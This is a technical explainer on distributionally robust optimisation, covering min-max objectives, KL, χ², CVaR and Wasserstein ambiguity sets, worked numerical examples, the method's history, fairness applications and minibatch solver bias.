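# Distributionally robust optimisation and how its worst-case player is modelled

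## The worst-case player and the objective it defines

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making decisions, or training models, when nobody knows exactly which probability distribution future data will follow. The designer specifies a set of plausible distributions and looks for the decision whose worst result across the set is best. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the method to statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it for models that must cope with data unlike their training data.

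Distributionally robust optimisation amounts to a game in which a learner chooses the model's parameters to make the loss small, while an adversary chooses the data distribution to make it large. The adversary is a mathematical device, and whoever formulates the problem must decide which distributions it may choose. That decision changes what the trained model is good for.

### Average loss and where it falls short

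A loss function scores a model's mistake on one example. For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, and a model with parameters $\theta$, write the score as $\ell(x,y,\theta)$. It might be the squared gap between a predicted and an actual price or, for a classifier, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), takes $n$ training examples and looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

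$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i,\theta).$$

ERM uses the average loss over many training examples because it is close to the expected loss on a new example, provided the new example comes from the same distribution. When the distribution differs, researchers call the change distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic model on older patients than before. In label shift, the frequency of the outputs changes, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) states that ERM "offers no protection against this mismatch".

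Averages also hide failures within the training data. A group that makes up 1% of the examples has only a 1% weight in the average loss, so failing on that group raises the average very little. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list cases where researchers have seen accuracy drop for this reason: unfamiliar topics and accents, writers of a different age, and skin colours that are rare in the training images.

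### The min-max objective

DRO replaces the single average with a maximum over many:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(x,y,\theta)\big]\qquad\text{with }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and }q\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of parameters the learner can choose from, $q$ is a distribution over examples, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set (many papers call it the uncertainty set), which contains the distributions the adversary can choose from. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{q}$, also written $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}$, means the expected value when examples come from $q$. For each $\theta$, the adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest expected loss, and the learner picks the $\theta$ for which that highest expected loss is lowest.

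DRO lies between two familiar problems, which correspond to the extreme choices of $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the distribution of the training data, the adversary has no choice and DRO reduces to ERM. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution over the possible examples, the adversary puts all the probability on the single worst example, and the result is classical robust optimisation, which many practitioners find too cautious.

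Most ambiguity sets in machine learning are centred on a nominal distribution $p$, usually that of the training data, and have a radius that limits how far the adversary's distribution may be from $p$. Two measures of this distance are in common use.

One starts from the likelihood ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, the adversary's probability of an example divided by its nominal probability. This ratio acts as a weight, because the expected loss under $q$ equals the expected value under $p$ of the ratio times the loss. A ratio of 5 makes an example count five times over. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, taken over the adversary's distribution:

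$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and infinite if $q$ gives positive probability to an outcome that $p$ rules out. An adversary with a finite KL radius can therefore only change the probabilities of outcomes that $p$ allows.

The Wasserstein distance treats probability as mass that the adversary can move. The designer sets a cost for moving one unit of mass from one example to another, and the distance, in its simplest form, is the least average cost of turning $p$ into $q$. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) points out that the cost can encode prior knowledge. For example, an infinite cost forbids a move.

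The two measures can give very different values. If every thermometer in the training data reads 20.0 degrees and every later one reads 20.1, the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance, based on the difference in degrees, is 0.1.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and data from two groups. Group A makes up 90% of the data and has loss $\theta^2$, while group B makes up 10% and has loss $(1-\theta)^2$. Group A has zero loss only at $\theta=0$ and group B only at $\theta=1$, so no value of $\theta$ gives both groups zero loss.

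ERM minimises $0.9\,\theta^2+0.1\,(1-\theta)^2$. The derivative is $2\theta-0.2$, which vanishes at $\theta=0.1$. The loss there is 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B.

Now suppose the adversary can choose any mixture of the two groups. It puts all its weight on the group with the higher loss, which is B when $\theta<0.5$ and A when $\theta>0.5$. The learner therefore minimises the larger of the two losses, which is lowest where the curves cross, at $\theta=0.5$, with a loss of 0.25 on both groups.

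A smaller ambiguity set gives an intermediate solution. If the adversary can raise B's share to at most 30%, which corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.15, the learner chooses $\theta=0.3$.

| Adversary's freedom | $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average on the 90:10 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| B's share up to 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Any mixture | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

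Protecting group B raises group A's loss twenty-five-fold between the top row and the bottom row, and nearly triples the average loss. If the deployment data has the same 90:10 mix as the training data, this is a poor tradeoff for average performance.

At $\theta=0.5$, the adversary gets 0.25 from every mixture, so every mixture is a best response, meaning an optimal choice against the learner's current parameters. Against a mixture with share $w$ on B, the learner's best choice is $\theta=w$, so the learner stays at 0.5 only if $w=0.5$. Equal weights are therefore the adversary's equilibrium choice. They correspond to likelihood ratios of about 0.56 on A and exactly 5 on B, and to a KL divergence of about 0.51.

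### Order of play and equilibrium

The DRO objective defines a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner commits to $\theta$ first, and the adversary chooses $q$ after seeing it. Reversing the order gives $\max_q\min_\theta$, in which the adversary commits first. A player never does worse by moving second, so the value of the reversed game is at most that of the original.

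In the two-group example, the value is 0.25 whichever player moves first. If the adversary starts by announcing a share $w$, the learner chooses $\theta=w$ and incurs a loss of $w(1-w)$, which the adversary maximises by setting $w=1/2$. The order would matter if the adversary could not mix the groups and had to choose one. It could still force a loss of 0.25 by moving second, but moving first would give a loss of 0, because the learner would set $\theta$ to 0 or 1 to match the chosen group.

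When the order makes no difference and both players have an optimal choice, those choices form a Nash equilibrium, or saddle point: a pair $(\theta^*,q^*)$ from which neither side gains by departing alone. In symbols, and with the example left out of the notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(\theta^*)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\ell(\theta^*)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\ell(\theta)]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,\ q\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

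The right-hand inequality implies that the robust parameters $\theta^*$ are also what ordinary training would find on data from $q^*$, which statisticians call the least favourable distribution. For example, ERM on an equal mix of A and B gives $\theta=0.5$. The adversary's equilibrium strategy must meet stricter conditions than a best response, and the difference can be visible. In an image-classification experiment, Shafiee and colleagues found that images from the adversary's best response could fool only the algorithm, while images from its equilibrium strategy could also fool a person.

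The standard condition for swapping the minimum and the maximum is Sion's minimax theorem, which an earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019), applies to DRO. The theorem requires convex and compact choice sets on both sides, an expected loss that is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $q$ (slightly weaker conditions suffice), and some continuity. The expected loss is always concave in $q$ because it is linear in the probabilities. Convexity of $\mathcal{Q}$ means that the adversary may choose any mixture of two distributions in the set. Convexity in $\theta$ is the hard condition to satisfy, and it fails for neural networks.

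To see what goes wrong, suppose the example used square roots instead of squares, so that A's loss is $\sqrt{\theta}$ and B's is $\sqrt{1-\theta}$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If the learner moves first, its best choice is still $\theta=0.5$, with a loss of about 0.71 on both groups. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is still equal weights, but the learner now responds by choosing one end of the interval, where the average loss is only 0.5. The two values differ, so there is no saddle point. If the players take turns, they cycle forever. The learner moves to the end that favours one group, the adversary puts all its weight on the other group, and the learner moves to the opposite end. No reweighting of the data would make ordinary training return $\theta=0.5$.

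Michel and colleagues concede that, for large models, nothing guarantees that the two players will converge to an equilibrium when both update by gradient steps at the same time, or that an equilibrium exists. They go ahead on practical grounds, because generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a network trained to detect its fakes, lack the same guarantees and have still produced good images.

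### What the objective guarantees

For any parameters $\theta$, let $V$ be the highest expected loss that the adversary can reach by choosing a distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. By definition, the expected loss is at most $V$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, including the deployment distribution if it lies there. The bound requires neither convexity nor an equilibrium, so it also holds in the square-root example. Minimising $V$ over $\theta$ gives the lowest such bound.

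If the deployment distribution lies outside the uncertainty set, the DRO objective gives no bound on the deployment loss. Suppose a third group, C, appears after training, with loss $(1+\theta)^2$. The ERM solution has a loss of 1.21 on C, and the DRO solution has a loss of 2.25. Robustness to mixtures of A and B made the model worse on C, and the objective included nothing to prevent this.

Even inside the set, the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, $V$. A training procedure that finds a weaker adversary produces a number below $V$, which need not bound anything. The nominal distribution also usually comes from a finite dataset, which introduces sampling error. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe theorems that account for this error by showing that, with a chosen probability over the draw of the training data, the worst-case loss computed from the sample is at least the true expected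 loss. Even a correct bound may not be very informative. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* notes that existing theory covers either performance with no shift or the worst case over the whole set. A user wants to know how the model will perform in the one environment where it is deployed.

### Where the second player came from

The idea of treating an unknown distribution as an opponent's move is older than machine learning. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter choosing a decision rule without knowing the true distribution. His minimax rule picks the one whose greatest expected loss is smallest (economists, who count gains instead of losses, call this maximin). Wald recognised this as a zero-sum game in John von Neumann's sense, with Nature as the other player, but noted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes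 to maximize" the experimenter's risk. He argued that, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, it is perhaps not unreasonable to act as if Nature were hostile, and that the theorems are useful even to someone who does not make that assumption.

Herbert Scarf put the idea to work in 1958, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, which Kuhn and colleagues treat as the start of DRO proper. A shopkeeper must order stock before demand arrives and knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Let each unsold unit cost $d$ and each unit of unmet demand cost $m$. In the notation of *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023), but with $s$ for the order, the worst-case expected cost is

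$$d(s-\mu)+\frac{m+d}{2}\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(s-\mu)^2}-(s-\mu)\right),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $s=\mu+\sigma(m-d)/(2\sqrt{md})$. With a mean and variance of 50, and a missed sale four times as costly as a leftover, the shopkeeper orders about 55.

Scarf's adversary chooses a distribution in which demand takes one of only two values. Wang, Glynn and Ye, in a passage quoted in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018), call such worst cases "often unrealistic". A shop with years of sales records could easily rule that distribution out, but it stays in the ambiguity set because its mean and variance are right. This complaint led researchers in the 2010s to build ambiguity sets as neighbourhoods of the observed data.

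Economists arrived at the same worst-case player by studying how people choose. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one whose mix of red and blue they do not know. Many prefer the known urn whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability of red in the unknown urn can explain this, because red and blue cannot both be less likely than one half. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) explains it by assuming that the bettor considers a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. Hansen and Sargent's *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001) describes this rule as a game against "a malevolent nature".

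They then used that opponent to model people who distrust their own economic models. A maximising agent chooses a policy, and a minimising agent distorts the model, incurring a penalty proportional to the KL divergence (which they call relative entropy). An infinite penalty reduces the problem to ordinary control theory. In their monetary-policy illustration, the robust rules did worse than the ordinary optimal rule when the model was right and better when it was wrong enough, the same trade-off as in the two-group table. The economist Kenneth Kasa, who builds on their work, calls the opponent an "evil agent" and acknowledges that robustness here comes from pessimism, which is limited by a bound on the agent's actions.

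### An imagined opponent and a real one

DRO's adversary can do only what the ambiguity set permits, and its only objective is to raise the learner's loss. It is not meant to represent an intruder in any of these papers. A real attacker has its own goals and may do things that no designer thought to list, so a model trained against DRO's adversary may be no safer from hackers. A designer with no enemies may still want such an adversary, to guard against an unlucky sample or a change of population.

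In adversarial training, the designer tries to make the imagined opponent resemble a real one. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) treats this as a special case of Wasserstein DRO in which the adversary's only move is to shift each input within fixed limits. The designer also chooses whether the second player is hostile. The same paper covers distributionally favourable optimisation, where that player picks the *best* distribution in the set. This suits a designer who suspects that the data are corrupt or make the task look harder than it is.

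The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ contains and how the training procedure represents the adversary's choice among them. The set must be large enough to include the distributions that matter, but Michel and colleagues warn that too large a set includes distributions on which no model can do well. The learner also has to find the adversary's choice repeatedly during training, at least approximately, so the set must have a form that a computer can search.

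## The adversary as a reweighter of the training data

The easiest ambiguity set to search is one in which the adversary can reweight the training examples but cannot alter them or add new ones. With $n$ examples, it chooses $n$ weights that sum to one. ERM is the special case in which every weight is $1/n$.

Limiting the adversary to reweighting the training data has mostly practical advantages. Modellers don't have to specify which groups a model might fail, because the adversary puts more weight on examples with high losses. For the usual ambiguity sets, its best response is a formula or a short calculation, so the learner trains against the actual worst case in the set rather than a weak approximation. Statisticians have also proved how much data the method needs and that no other estimator could need much less.

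### Measuring how far the weights have moved

An f-divergence measures the distance between the adversary's distribution $q$ and the nominal distribution $p$ by applying a function $f$ to the likelihood ratio and averaging:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_p\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right)\right].$$

The function $f$ must be convex, with $f(1)=0$ so that leaving the weights unchanged gives zero divergence. Its shape determines which changes are penalised most. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalises very large ratios more heavily. Setting $f(t)=0$ for ratios up to $1/\alpha$ and $f(t)=\infty$ above that caps the weights and produces CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. An f-divergence ball is the set of all $q$ with $D_f(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius.

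### The KL adversary's best response

Write $\ell_i$ for the model's current loss on example $i$. An adversary with KL radius $\rho$ solves

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho,\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

Lagrange's method turns each constraint into a price. Let $\tau$ be the price of one unit of KL divergence, and $\eta$ the price that keeps the weights summing to one:

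$$L=\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\Big(\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)-\rho\Big)-\eta\Big(\sum_i q_i-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i-\tau\log(nq_i)-\tau-\eta=0$. So $\log(nq_i)$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for every example. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the weights sum to one, gives

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

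Putting these weights back into $L$ leaves a function of $\tau$ alone, and its minimum is the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\tau\ge 0}\ \left\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\right\}.$$

The second term is the log-average-exponential of the losses. Its gradient in $\theta$ is $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i$, the ordinary training gradient with the examples reweighted by the worst-case weights $q_i$. This term replaces the adversary, so the min-max problem becomes a minimisation, which is convex if the loss is convex.

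Suppose a dataset has four examples, with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0. The average loss is 0.575. At $\tau=1$ the exponentials are about 1.105 for each easy example and 7.389 for the hard one, so the hard example gets weight $7.389/10.705\approx0.69$, and the expected loss rises to about 1.41. The KL divergence of these weights from uniform is about 0.43, so an adversary with a radius of 0.43 would choose them. The hard example's weight is 0.33 at $\tau=5$ and 0.94 at $\tau=0.5$.

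Designers often replace the radius with a fixed $\tau$, which penalises divergence instead of limiting it. The two versions can give the same weights at any one point in training, but not throughout. As the gaps between losses shrink, a fixed $\tau$ gives flatter weights and so weakens the adversary, whereas a fixed radius still lets it reweight the data as strongly as before.

### The χ² and CVaR adversaries

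The same calculation with the χ² divergence gives likelihood ratios that rise linearly with the loss above some threshold and are zero below it. Examples below the threshold drop out of training, which never happens with exponential weights. In the four-example dataset, a χ² radius of 0.5 gives the hard example a weight of 0.68, and a radius of 1.5 gives it all the weight.

For CVaR the best response needs only a sort. The adversary gives the highest losses the largest weight the cap allows, $1/(\alpha n)$, and works down the list until the weights sum to one. Over the worst half of four examples the cap is 0.5, so the hard example gets 0.5, the easy ones share the rest, and the CVaR is $0.5\times2.0+0.5\times0.1=1.05$. An equivalent form, useful for training, is

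$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\ \left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)\right\}.$$

| Adversary | How weight depends on loss | Weight on the hard example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | Not at all | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| CVaR, worst half | Equal up to a cap | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| χ², radius 0.5 | Linearly, above a threshold | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| KL, $\tau=1$ | Exponentially | 0.69 | 1.41 |

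CVaR is also the clearest example of why this adversary doesn't need group labels. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that CVaR's ambiguity set contains exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. A low CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ therefore guarantees a low expected loss for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of.

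In the earlier example with groups A and B in a 90:10 split, if every member of a group has the same loss, the average over the worst tenth equals the larger of the two group losses. The learner therefore chooses $\theta=0.5$, as it would with group labels. If losses vary within groups, the worst tenth contains both members of B and high-loss members of A, and the guarantee for B becomes looser. Duchi and Namkoong analyse an example with such variation, in which a learner estimates a mean from several populations with Gaussian noise. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, the estimate moves from the overall mean to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any population's centre, again without group labels.

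### A radius that shrinks and a radius that stays

One reason to use a radius is that the training sample may be unrepresentative by chance, even if future data will come from the same source. This risk falls as the sample grows, so the radius should shrink. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) studies a χ² radius of $\rho/n$ and finds that the adversary's effect is then approximately to add a penalty for the variance of the loss.

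Let $u_i=q_i-1/n$ be the change in each weight, and $\bar\ell$ the average loss. The changes sum to zero, so the adversary's expected loss is $\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. The radius limits $\sum_i u_i^2$ to $2\rho/n^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible gain comes from making $u_i$ proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$, and the worst-case loss is

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,s^2}{n}},$$

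where $s^2$ is the variance of the losses in the sample. The formula is exact if none of the resulting weights is negative, and otherwise it is an upper bound. In the four-example dataset, $\rho=2$ gives a radius of 0.5 and adds 0.82 to the average. With 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the same $\rho$ adds only 0.026.

The adversary therefore penalises models whose losses vary a lot, which is sensible because their averages are the least reliable. Maurer and Pontil had proposed adding this penalty directly, but the standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex in $\theta$, and the resulting problem can be intractable. The worst-case version is convex whenever the loss is. The worst-case loss is also an approximate upper bound on the model's true expected loss, since the chance that the true loss exceeds it by more than a term of order $\rho/n$ falls exponentially in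 $\rho$. In one constructed problem, the error of the robust solution falls as $\log n/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for ERM. In classical problems with a well-specified model, however, ERM is already efficient and the penalty adds bias.

The other worry is that the population itself will change. More data from the old population doesn't protect against that, so the radius has to stay fixed as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper analyses this case for divergences in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. A smaller $k$ penalises large ratios less, which enlarges the ambiguity set and increases the amount of data needed. For $k=2$, the χ² case, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best achievable falls as $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms, which is the usual rate. For $k=1.5$ it falls only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data instead of four. The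 paper's matching lower bounds show that no estimator can improve on these rates. The KL divergence is the limit $k=1$, where the worst-case loss may be infinite if the losses have heavy tails.

The simulation results match the theory's predictions. In one simulation, linear classifiers were trained on 100 points, and the true decision boundary was then rotated. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, while training against the most cautious adversary, $k=1.5$, gave the lowest average loss after a large rotation. In another simulation, the relation between input and output changed for 5% of the data, and a larger radius lowered the 90th-percentile loss but slightly raised the average.

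Those are problems in which no single $\theta$ is best for everyone. Duchi and Namkoong show that when a linear model is correct for the whole population and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimise the worst-case loss for every f-divergence. There is then no trade-off between parts of the population, and the adversary only makes estimation less efficient.

### Fairness without group labels

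The best-known application of the fixed radius is in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). The paper studies services, such as speech recognition, whose provider does not know users' demographics and retrains the model on whoever is still using it. When the model serves a group badly, members of that group leave, so the group contributes less data and the next model serves it even worse.

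In their model, group $k$ gains $b_k$ new users per round, and a fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of its existing users stay, where $R_k$ is the group's expected loss and $\nu$ falls as the loss rises. The expected number of users $\lambda_k$ then follows

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k.$$

Even a fair starting point can be unstable under ERM. Suppose two equal groups want the answers −1 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group's users stay each round, where $R$ is the group's loss. ERM predicts the mean, 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. If one group is then 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, the mean moves 0.01 towards the larger group. That group's loss falls by about 2%, so about 2% more of its members stay. By the next round it is about $3/e\approx1.1\%$ above its balanced size, and the imbalance keeps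 growing by about a tenth every round.

DRO breaks the loop by keeping every group's loss low enough that no group shrinks away. The radius is based on a guess at the smallest group's share, $\alpha$. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose χ² divergence omits the factor of ½, use a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is larger than necessary. A group's likelihood ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so its mean square under $p$ is at most $1/\alpha$, and a radius of $1/\alpha-1$ already covers the group. For a 20% minority, the radius could be 4 instead of 16. The excess matters less in practice, because they tune a threshold $\eta$ and minimise the average of $\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2$, which ignores users with losses below $\eta$.

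In a simulated classification task with two groups, accuracy for the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds in most ERM runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%. The team then tested autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple language models, which predict each word from the one before, on 366,361 tweets with five mixes of the two dialects, once with ERM and once with DRO. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets using one of the ten systems, rated it from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers put these answers into the feedback model and estimated that DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority.

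This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The researchers assigned a dialect to each worker through the tweets, regardless of how the worker spoke, and simulated the departures. Minority users also ended up more satisfied than the majority, which equalising losses should not produce. The workers' comments suggest that they cared more about completing slang than common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of what they wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the high-loss group that the adversary upweights may differ from the groups with a history of discrimination. The adversary may also upweight mislabelled examples, which have high losses too but may not belong to any one group.

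### Solvers and minibatch bias

The formulas above require the loss on every training example before the learner can take a step. Large models train on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. This works for ERM because the average gradient over random minibatches equals the true gradient, which is not the case for DRO.

In the four-example dataset, CVaR over the worst half is 1.05, but estimates from minibatches drawn with replacement average less than that. With one example per batch, the adversary has nothing to reweight, so DRO reduces to ERM and the estimate averages 0.575. With two, the CVaR is the larger of the two losses, which averages 0.93. With four, the average is 1.00. The bias is always downward because, in the form of CVaR that minimises over $\eta$, the minimisation is done separately for each batch, whereas the true objective uses one $\eta$ for the whole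 dataset.

In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) worked out how large the batches must be. The bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for CVaR, where $n$ is now the batch size, and of order $1/n$ when the adversary faces a χ² penalty rather than a χ² limit. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) adds a bound for a KL ball, proportional to $\rho/\sqrt n$. None of these bounds depends on the size of the full dataset, so the batches need not grow with it.

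Levy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained image networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, training came within 2% of the best objective value in 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 examples, compared with 380 minutes with the full dataset. The bias was small for most objectives once batches had more than 10 examples. Robust training had a more modest effect on accuracy, raising it by about 4 points in the ten worst ImageNet classes and lowering the average by about 1 point.

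Multilevel Monte Carlo aims to remove the bias that comes from using small batches. It takes a small batch at every step and occasionally a much larger one, then estimates a correction by comparing the larger batch's gradient with the gradients of its two halves. Scaling up these rare corrections makes the gradient estimate equal, on average, to one from a large batch. The method's guarantee is optimal for CVaR and penalised χ², up to logarithmic factors, but in the experiments it was much slower than plain minibatches because the corrections were so noisy. This is a good reason to be cautious about any solver recommended mainly for its worst-case bound.

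Later work addresses the bias in different ways. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) presented Prospect, which has a single learning rate to tune and converged two to three times faster than baselines on image, text and tabular data. *Drago* (2024) extended minibatch methods to a broad family of penalised objectives, including those based on f-divergences. The guarantees in both papers assume regularised losses that are far better behaved than a deep network's.

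For the KL adversary, the most interesting recent proposal changes the divergence instead of the solver. The logarithm sits outside the average in the log-average-exponential, which is where the bias comes from. An extra variable can remove it, but leaves raw exponentials that may overflow. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, cap every likelihood ratio at a number $c$ by using what they call the Safe KL divergence. With $\tau=1$, the learner minimises

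$$a-1+c\;\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\Big(1+\frac{e^{\ell-a}}{c}\Big)\right]$$

over both $\theta$ and the extra variable $a$. This is an ordinary average, so minibatch gradients are unbiased for it at any batch size, and the objective approaches the KL version as $c$ grows. In the four-example dataset, a cap of 2 lowers the hard example's weight from 0.69 to 0.41.

The bias is now in the objective, where the designer can at least see and control it. A high cap stays close to KL but allows large gradients. In Gladin and colleagues' guarantee for convex losses, one error term is proportional to $c/\sqrt N$ after $N$ steps and another to $1/c$. Balancing the two gives an error of order $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times as many steps. In their experiments, the method was competitive with specialised baselines.

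Other solvers suit particular needs. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) addresses the rarity of tail events in CVaR problems with importance sampling, which draws informative examples more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) uses one algorithm for CVaR, the log-average-exponential and a mean-variance objective, and tests it on investment portfolios. For deep networks, *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) proves convergence by tracking how far the adversary's current weights are from its best response. These methods solve different objectives under different assumptions, so their guarantees can't be used to rank them.

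The guarantees may soon improve quickly. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for optimisation algorithms and prove bounds on the computation these algorithms need. The proof checker Lean verified each result. They report more than 100 new results across optimisation. However, a better bound does not establish how fast a method runs on a real network, as the multilevel estimator showed.

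### What reweighting cannot reach

The χ² and CVaR adversaries, like the KL adversary, can only reweight points that have positive probability under the nominal distribution, which in practice is the training set. If a hospital's records include no patients over 80, these adversaries cannot add one, however large the radius. A better solver does not change this, because it does not enlarge the ambiguity set.

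Reweighting helps a group with very few training examples little more than it helps a group with none. An adversary can make five recordings of a rare accent count as much as five hundred, but the learner still has only five recordings, and a flexible model may memorise them instead of learning the accent. Once it has, their losses are low and the adversary stops giving them extra weight. For some classification losses, reweighting provably leaves the trained classifier unchanged.

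Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge the appeal of Wasserstein balls, which do let the worst case include inputs outside the data. But in 2018 they judged that tractable versions existed only in restrictive settings and were still hard to compute.

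## The adversary as a perturber of data points

An adversary inside a Wasserstein ball can change the training examples themselves, up to a limit set by the ball's radius. If a hospital's records stop at age 80, this adversary can turn a patient of 79 into one of 82, as long as the three-year change fits within the limit. The designer doesn't need data from older patients, but must specify how much each kind of change counts towards the limit.

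Adversarial training is the special case in which the adversary can change each input only up to a fixed limit. It is a defence against changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but still make a neural network misclassify it. Two papers from 2017 worked out the connection between adversarial training and Wasserstein DRO.

The adversary's choices depend heavily on the cost assigned to each change. Designers usually set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so the adversary changes the input and keeps the label. This is safe when the change is a slight shift in a photograph's brightness. It is less safe when the patient's age changes from 79 to 82, because the correct diagnosis may differ between those ages, and the patient's other measurements stay those of a 79-year-old unless the adversary changes them too.

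### From a ball of distributions to one example

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, with points anywhere in the input space, so a direct search is hopeless. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get around this with a duality result. Write $z$ for an example $(x,y)$ and leave $\theta$ out of the loss. Then

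$$\sup_{q:\,W_c(q,p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim p}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]\right\}.$$

The left side is the worst-case loss over the ball. On the right, $z_0$ is an example from the nominal distribution, $z$ is the point the adversary moves it to, and $c(z,z_0)$ is the transport cost of the move. The multiplier $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The inner supremum is the most the adversary can get from one example after subtracting the penalty. The term $\gamma\rho$ offsets the penalty on an average transport cost of $\rho$, which the ball allows.

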